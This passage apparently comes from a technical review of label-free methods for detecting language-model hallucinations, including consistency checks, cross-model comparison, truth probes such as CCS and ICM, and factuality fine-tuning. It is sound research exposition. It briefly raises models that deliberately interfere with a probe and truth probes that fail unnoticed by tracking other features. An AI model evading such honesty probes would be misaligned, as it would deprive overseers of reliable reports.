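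That result follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those methods do not compare answers. Even a probe trained with truth labels on the model's internal state was worse at telling self-consistent errors from correct answers than it was with other errors.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a greater share of their errors were self-consistent, which resampling misses.

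A larger share of self-consistent errors can lower a detector's score even if the detector does not change, because its overall AUROC is roughly an average of its AUROCs on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC would therefore be about 0.78 if a quarter of a model's errors were self-consistent, and about 0.67 if half were.

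Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in two sizes of one OpenAI model. Students in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers in total, with 50 answers to one question in each run. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but agreed with itself more. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 62% and 36%. GPQA is multiple choice, and part of the agreement came from the order of the options, so open-ended questions might give lower figures.

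Newer models also repeat errors on open-ended questions. Of the answers that passed Kalai and colleagues' agreement check on SimpleQA, 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were wrong. Two answers can agree by chance, so comparing 15 samples would catch some of these errors. Any method that treats agreement as correctness has the same weakness, including reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer.

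### Checking against a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Xue and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of two models and measured how well the first model's answers agreed with the second's. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC by 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model helped somewhat.

To save computation, the system consults the second model only when the first model's answers disagree moderately. If the answers nearly all agree, the system accepts them, and if they vary widely, it flags an error. This kept 95% of the gain while consulting the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions. The saving is modest when the second model is large. For a 7-billion-parameter model checked by a 70-billion-parameter one, consulting the larger model on 72% of questions still adds about seven times the computation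 of the original sampling.

The version that uses less compute also accepts the most consistent answers without a check, so self-consistent errors never reach the second model. The thresholds come from 400 questions with known answers, so the method is not fully unsupervised.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score answers without labels or repeated sampling. They run a second model once over the first model's answer to get the probability that the second model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the answer's perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity means that the second model would probably not have written that answer.

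On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, checking one model's answers with a second model had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own token-level uncertainty. The gain was much larger for some pairs of models. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance. On trivia questions, the first model's own probabilities often did as well as the second model's check or better. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the perplexity check but required 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

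Tan and colleagues used a second model to detect self-consistent errors. They trained one probe on the first model's activations and another on the activations of a second model reading the same answer, then combined the two scores. For probes trained on the other set of questions, combining the scores raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

Much of that gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Llama-3.1-70B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the probe on Qwen alone scored 0.825, the probe on Llama alone scored 0.874, and the combination scored 0.879. A developer able to run the larger model on every answer could have it answer the questions instead. But a second model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the score, to between 0.836 and 0.845, so greater knowledge cannot explain all of the gain.

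### Gradient sensitivity

Liew and colleagues look for repeated errors without a second model. They reason that a model learns a well-supported fact from many different contexts, so small disturbances hardly affect it, whereas a memorised error depends on a few patterns and is easier to disrupt. They measure this with the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much, and in which direction, a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the probability of an answer.

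The method takes the model's own answer as a pseudo-label and picks out the name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan". It computes the gradient for that name in the last block of the network, adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question, and computes the gradient again. The score is

size of the first gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If noise barely changes the gradient's direction, the score is close to zero and the answer counts as stable knowledge.

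Liew and colleagues tested this on questions where five sampled answers largely agreed. With Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three sets of questions, gradient sensitivity reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. In one of the six cases, the answer-counting version of semantic entropy scored 0.761, almost matching gradient sensitivity's 0.766. Semantic entropy did better than in Tan and colleagues' test, probably because the answers in this test only had to largely agree, which left some variation.

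The method needs access to a model's gradients, which companies do not offer for closed models, and it works only on answers that contain a name. It may also flag correct but rare facts, since a model may have memorised those from a few passages too. The amount of noise matters more than Liew and colleagues suggest when they describe the results as stable. On a test that included all kinds of errors, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise. Without truth labels, a developer cannot tell which amount of noise works best.

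### Whether models share their errors

A second model can't expose an error that it also makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure understates the risk, because Llama could give the same wrong answer in most samples without giving it in every one.

Multiple-choice tests show far more overlap. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Multiple choice exaggerates the overlap because two models guessing independently among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, while an open question has many more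 possible wrong answers. But 87% is still far above the third expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

On open-ended questions, models can all be wrong and still give different answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On open-ended mathematics, all the models got the same 5.2% of problems wrong. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3%. No vote can pick a correct answer to these problems because no model gave one, but a disagreement check could still flag them if the wrong answers differ.

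Developers often pick a second model from another company in the hope that it will fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They used probes to read each model's verdict on true and false claims, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

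false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives a false agreement of 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Halving both models' error rates would lower it to 4.2%, even at a correlation of 0.36. In the experiment, pairing models from different families instead of the same family changed false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second model therefore reduces false agreement more than choosing one from a different family.

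Gorbett and colleagues also show how to prove, without labels, that two models share some errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and this test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

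The test sets no upper limit on the number of errors it misses. Two models that both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject its opposite are as consistent as two models that answer correctly.

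## Recovering true and false from unlabelled statements

A claim and its opposite cannot both be true. Gorbett and colleagues used this fact to prove that two models share some errors, and other researchers have used it to train a probe that sorts statements into true and false. Training such a probe is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already represents as true without truth labels. These methods classify statements supplied to them, and identifying a false statement does not reveal the right answer.

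### Contrast-consistent search

A model that learned to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its internal activations carry the correct answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read that answer from the activations with contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
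2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe that converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true.

The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If it gives the "Yes" text a probability of p⁺ and the "No" text a probability of p⁻, the loss for that pair is

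(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent, but the second term would add 0.25. To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first example.

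Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Suppose that somebody called Maria has answered "Yes" to two questions, one of them wrongly:

| Text | Is it true? | Does it match Maria's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is Lima the capital of Peru? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is Lima the capital of Peru? No | 0 | 0 |
| Is Oslo the capital of Chile? Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Is Oslo the capital of Chile? No | 1 | 0 |

A probe that outputs the "true" column has a loss of zero, but so does one that outputs the "Maria" column, because her answer also matches exactly one text in each pair. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out more generally that the probabilities of any yes-or-no property, not just truth, should add up to 1.

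Normalisation removes some of these rival features. In the two pairs above, the statements that match Maria's opinion are the ones ending in "Yes", so subtracting the averages would erase her opinion. In a larger set where she answers "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others, her opinion would remain, as truth does. Normalisation can also erase truth if the correct answer to every question is "Yes", because the true statements are then the ones ending in "Yes".

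The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without indicating which is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of true and false scored higher on the test set, which requires labels, although they outline a way to choose without them.

The tests of CCS covered six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and reading comprehension. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had already trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The gain from CCS varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% with T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% with RoBERTa.

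Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This is the best evidence in their paper that activations can hold an answer that the output does not. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which weakens the evidence, so the wrong answers may have mattered less than the unusual prompt.

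Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method, did nearly as well. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair, without using either term of the loss, and got 70.1%. Most of CCS's performance therefore comes from the pairs and the normalisation, and very little from the logical consistency that motivated it.

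### Sorting a model's own answers

CCS needs questions with two possible answers. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) instead uses free-form answers that a model has already given, such as a chatbot's answers in ordinary use. It records the activation at the end of each answer, subtracts the average, and finds the few directions along which the activations vary most. Answers whose activations lie far out along those directions receive the pseudo-label "hallucinated", and the rest receive "truthful". It then trains a small neural network on these pseudo-labels to score new answers.

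On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B. Semantic entropy reached 0.622, CCS 0.613, and a detector trained on correct labels 0.810. On trivia questions, HaloScope scored 0.774, slightly ahead of the 0.760 for a method that compares the wording of repeated answers. In use, HaloScope needs only one answer per question. Du and colleagues chose the network layer, the number of directions and the cut-off with 100 labelled examples, so the method is not entirely label-free.

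HaloScope relies on hallucinations being the outliers, which Du and colleagues justify by assuming that most answers are truthful. This assumption fails on a set of obscure questions that a model mostly gets wrong, where the outliers could just as well be the correct answers.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims at once and looks for the labels that fit together best. A set of labels scores

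α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, ICM hides the label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. If the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict from the rest. The number α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

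Wen and colleagues' formula can give a useless labelling a higher score than the correct one. An example uses four claims: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 9 × 6 = 54 and 9 × 6 = 56. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 when it has the other three, the log probabilities sum to 4 ln 0.9, or −0.42, and the score is about −21. If all four claims are labelled "True" instead, the model can continue that pattern without doing any arithmetic, so it might give each label 0.95, which brings the score to about −10. A multiplication has only one correct product, so this labelling contains two contradictions. The formula counts each of them twice, which lowers the score to about −14, still higher than the −21 for the correct labels.

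For this reason, ICM repairs contradictions directly while it searches for labels:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

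The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by five points when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. It can also revisit claims it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Once the labels are complete, developers fine-tune the model on them and test it on new claims.

Wen and colleagues tried this on three tasks with roughly 2,000 to 2,600 training examples each. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. In GSM8K verification, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K verification and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. CCS is a probe, and the other columns report fine-tuned models.

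| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | Crowdsourced labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K verification | 78.1 | 77.0 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On the two tasks with correct answers, ICM came within about a point of training on those answers. On Alpaca, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels, although this task concerns preferences rather than truth. Each crowdsourced training label came from one person, while each test label came from a majority vote of four people.

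Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from a copy of the data and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. They then tested labels with the same number of errors placed at random, which gave clearly worse results than ICM's. ICM's mistakes apparently fit the model's understanding of the task, so they disrupt it less than random ones.

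ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to label which poem in each pair was better. The labels were no more accurate than chance, since nothing in the model connects "better" with the sun.

### Simpler methods that do about as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ICM's components separately on the same data and suggests that most of them are unnecessary.

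Their main alternative is bootstrapped prompting. The model first labels some claims without any examples. Eight of those claims, with their labels, go into a prompt as examples, and the model labels a new batch. Labels from that batch become the examples for the next prompt. Between rounds, a consistency rule removes contradictions. For a mathematics problem, the rule marks as true the solution that the model rates highest and any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest false.

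Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap between the model with no help and the model with correct labels. Bootstrapping with the consistency rule closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the labels went into a prompt, and 91% to 99% when the model trained on them. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap in prompts. Since random labels carry no information about truth, much of the apparent gain comes from showing the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with.

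The original comparison also made the unaided models look worse than they were, because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a stray space. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, a Llama model tends to continue with a number, because its vocabulary normally attaches the space to the start of the next word. Removing the space improved the results without any labels.

A further problem with the TruthfulQA result is that ICM's consistency rule uses the benchmark's correct labels to decide which answers must share a label. For example, four wrong answers to one question name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the largest city of a certain kind, and the rule requires all four to have the same label. A model that recognises one of them as wrong automatically gets the other three right.

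ICM was also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with the original settings, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without truth labels, a developer would not have known when to stop. The search is slow as well, because checking each new label requires recomputing the prediction for every existing one. It took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

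None of the methods tested matched correct labels when more data was available. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training run mostly brings out what a model already has, whereas a large one with correct labels teaches it something new. This is a serious limit for reducing hallucinations, because many errors come from facts that the model never learned.

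### Why coherent labels tend to be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to it. This joint probability is the product of each answer's probability given the answers before it, so a coherent set is one that the model can easily predict as a whole. They show that bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence and that ICM maximises a closely related quantity.

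On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining. Qiu and colleagues prove that when a developer has a few correct labels, preferring coherent answers gives a worst-case guarantee on accuracy. The guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Without labels, their argument rests partly on a conjecture. The theory also implies that these methods should fail when the pretraining text repeats a misconception often enough, because answers that follow the misconception are then highly coherent.

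ICM's version of the score has an additional weakness. Wrong labels that support each other can score almost as well as correct ones, because each label is scored by how well the others predict it. Suppose that a model gives a joint probability of 0.895 to the correct labels for two claims, 0.095 to the two wrong labels and 0.005 to each combination of one correct and one wrong label. By joint probability, the correct pair is more than nine times as likely as the wrong pair. ICM's score instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other, which gives (0.895/0.900)², or 0.99, for the correct pair and (0.095/0.100)², or 0.90, for the wrong pair.

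### Prominent features that are not truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that methods like CCS find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Generalising the Maria example, they proved that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe reproduces that division with the lowest possible CCS loss. The proof doesn't show whether training would ever find such a probe, or whether a simple probe could even express it, so they ran experiments to find out.

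The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS and PCA were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA now separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Whether a CCS probe did so depended only on its random initialization.

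In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model with extra training in following instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

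In another experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice's answers but not her opinion of the text in question. In the examples, she answered questions about topics correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. PCA still mostly gave the correct answer, so the methods are not equally vulnerable to every distraction.

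The activations still contained the correct answers. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, and plots of the activations showed the reviews separating by sentiment within each of Alice's two groups. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another kind of failure, in which a truth probe can go wrong even though the truth can still be read from the activations. The difficulty is in specifying which of several features the probe should read.

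Researchers disagree about whether better methods can solve this. Collin Burns suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model of internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, including political movements and followers of superstitions. Any of these sets of beliefs would pass a consistency test if it were consistent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and offer mutual predictability as the answer. But labels for what Alice would say are also easy to predict from one another, so there is little reason to expect mutual predictability alone to reject them.

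### Testing the methods under harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because the data contained about as many true claims as false ones, no feature was more prominent than truth, and every question had an answer. They built data that lacks each of these advantages.

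They also tested training on labels for easier questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. Their easy questions ask whether one number is larger than another, which anybody can label. The methods were as follows:

| Method | How it works | Truth labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Reuse the model's own labels as examples in the next prompt | None |
| CCS | Minimise the consistency and confidence loss | None |
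| PCA | Use the direction in which pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Train a probe on number comparisons | Easy questions |
| Combined probe | Add the CCS loss on hard questions to the labelled loss on easy ones | Easy questions |
| Consensus ensemble | Add up the scores of many probes, reversing any that disagree with the rest | None |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Add up the scores of many probes, giving more weight to those that do well on number comparisons | Easy questions |

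The ensembles contained 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the leading directions from PCA. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also ran the models without examples, with randomly labelled examples and with correctly labelled examples. Every method classified claims without first generating any reasoning. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, except in the test with unanswerable questions, which used Llama 3.1 70B.

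**Features more prominent than truth.** The first test used mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a line in which the user reports that "a professor said the answer is" the number from one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the line carried no information about which was correct. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and rewriting one solution in another tense changed most by less than two.

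The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated in this data. Every method correctly sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing. But nearly every method still sorted them by leaning more than by correctness when the prompt was about factual correctness, including the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained only on numbers. Only the ensembles built from PCA directions matched correctness better than leaning.

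The LIAR result is more worrying than the results with Alice or the professor, because nobody added the distracting feature. Political leaning is already part of political statements. A developer who used one of these methods to find false claims in such text could end up detecting left-wing or right-wing opinions instead.

The ensembles did not succeed consistently. Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect sexually explicit comments in data from news sites that contained toxic comments too. Every method except bootstrapped prompting, including the PCA ensembles that had worked on LIAR, tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. They conclude that political leaning and toxicity are more "salient" to the model than the features they were trying to detect. They infer this from the failures, so it does not help a developer predict which feature a method will track on new data.

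**Unbalanced training data.** Real data rarely contains equal numbers of true and false claims. In theory this is a problem for CCS and PCA, because normalisation should remove the truth signal when the claims are all true or all false. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100% and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

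The results only half matched the prediction. CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Training data for detecting hallucinations is more likely to be skewed towards correct answers, the harmful case, because a good model answers most questions correctly.

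**Questions without a factual answer.** A useful detector should give less confident scores when a question has no answer that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method gives high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims.

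They measured this by how much of the variation in scores comes from the mathematics. If G and P stand for the mathematics and political scores, the measure is

½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²].

If the mathematics scores are all +4 or −4, in equal numbers, and the political scores are all +1 or −1, the measure is 8/8.5, or 94%. If the political scores are also +4 or −4, the measure falls to 50%, meaning the method's scores are equally confident for both. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. Some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, so they could separate right from wrong solutions but not answerable from unanswerable questions.

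The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to tell mathematics from politics, a prominent difference in this data but one unrelated to truth. In bootstrapped prompting, the model treated the political claims as ordinary factual ones. It ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, as Canavan and colleagues report in a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

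A developer who wanted a model to abstain when it does not know could not rely on confidence like this. However, this test did not include questions about obscure facts, which differ from value judgments. PGGB, for example, has a correct expansion even if a model has never come across it.

### How far the remedies helped

Truth may not be the most prominent feature, but an ensemble includes it if it is among the first hundred or so. Easy labels can then help to pick it out, because a probe that tracks political leaning should do no better than chance on number comparisons. Combinations of the two methods sometimes beat the simpler ones, but none was reliable on all three challenges. Adding more kinds of easy questions made little difference in a preliminary test on mathematics problems.

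Another proposed remedy changes the normalisation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that truth may not be the most prominent feature left after the last word has been removed. Its method groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately, which should cancel out any feature shared by a whole group, such as Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

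Canavan and colleagues list several limits to their tests. They tested no method that fine-tunes the model, and they used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. The failures do not prove that ICM followed by fine-tuning would fail similarly, although the success of bootstrapping on the easier data makes that a reasonable guess. Mixing school mathematics with political values is unrealistic, and the sharp contrast between the two probably caused some of the errors. A developer might correct an unbalanced training set by estimating the labels first and then resampling, but prominent features could distort those estimates. The tests do not cover models that deliberately interfere with a probe. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these methods could fail in real use without anybody noticing.

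### From judging to generating

The accuracy figures above all measure how well a method judges statements it is given. A good judge can also improve what a model writes, for example by choosing among several candidate answers, but it cannot supply a correct answer that is missing from them. If none of ten attempts at expanding PGGB gives the Production Guild of Great Britain, the judge can at best reject all ten, and the model has to abstain. Suppose the candidates include a correct answer for 60% of questions, and the judge picks it four times out of five in those cases. The model then answers 48% of questions correctly, and even a perfect judge could not raise this above 60%.

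Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train an assistant. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", and they fine-tuned a model on those labels to score new responses. They used its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with rewards based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were more accurate.

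This advantage of human labels seems to grow with model size. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. With 5,000 examples, ICM's scoring model was slightly better than the human-supervised one for Haiku but worse on average for Sonnet.

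The experiment shows that a capable assistant can be trained on labels produced without human input, but it does not show that the assistant states fewer falsehoods. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, which rates the overall quality of a response. The experiment did not measure how many of the assistants' factual claims were true or how often they declined to answer.

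## Fine-tuning a model on its own uncertainty

A detector that compares repeated answers has to sample several answers to every new question. Fine-tuning can move this sampling into training. Developers measure a model's uncertainty once, on a set of training prompts, then train the model either to prefer claims it is more certain of or to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, took the first approach with biographies and medical answers. Their method, FactTune, replaces human fact-checkers, who had needed about nine minutes per biography in earlier work, with an automatic score:

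1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims.
3. Each claim gets a score. In the retrieval version, a smaller model checks whether Wikipedia supports the claim. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. The score is the share of answers in the largest matching group.
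4. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average score becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies give 45 pairs.
5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability by a and the rejected answer's by b, the loss for that pair is

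−ln σ(β(ln a − ln b)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. At the start, a and b are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers it to 0.626.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer for two 7-billion-parameter models. The starting point is an ordinary fine-tuned version of each.

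| Model and task | Start: correct / wrong | Confidence version | Retrieval version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1, medical answers | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama 2, medical answers | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

The retrieval version added correct facts and removed wrong ones in all four cases, while the confidence version did not do both in any of them. On Llama 2's biographies, the confidence version removed as many errors as retrieval did, but it lost about one correct fact per biography where retrieval gained five. The main drawback of training without an outside check was therefore the loss of correct facts. But this loss did not always occur. When Tian and colleagues started from Llama 2's chat version instead, the confidence version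 raised correct facts per biography from 19.0 to 20.9 and cut wrong ones from 6.4 to 4.8.

The difference probably arises because the confidence score penalises true claims that the model is unsure about. If only 6 of 20 sampled answers give the right birthplace, and no other answer is more common, the claim scores 0.3 and lowers the biography's score. A check against Wikipedia would give the same claim full marks. The confidence score can also reward a false claim, because it measures how consistently the model answers the question and ignores what the biography stated. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers are "the cello", the false claim gets a perfect score.

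The retrieval version was trained and evaluated with the same kind of score, which could have inflated its results. But human raters also found that the share of correct facts rose, from 58% to 85% in Llama 1's biographies and from 66% to 84% in its medical answers. They did not rate the confidence version.

The confidence version also relies on models other than the one being trained. It uses GPT-3.5 to write the questions, and its confidence samples came from Llama 1 even when Llama 2 was being trained. When a simple program that picks out names replaced GPT-3.5, 69% of the facts in biographies were correct, compared with 84% for the best version that used GPT-3.5.

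### Other scores for long answers

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept the extraction of claims and the training on pairs but scored each claim by P(True), the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be correct.

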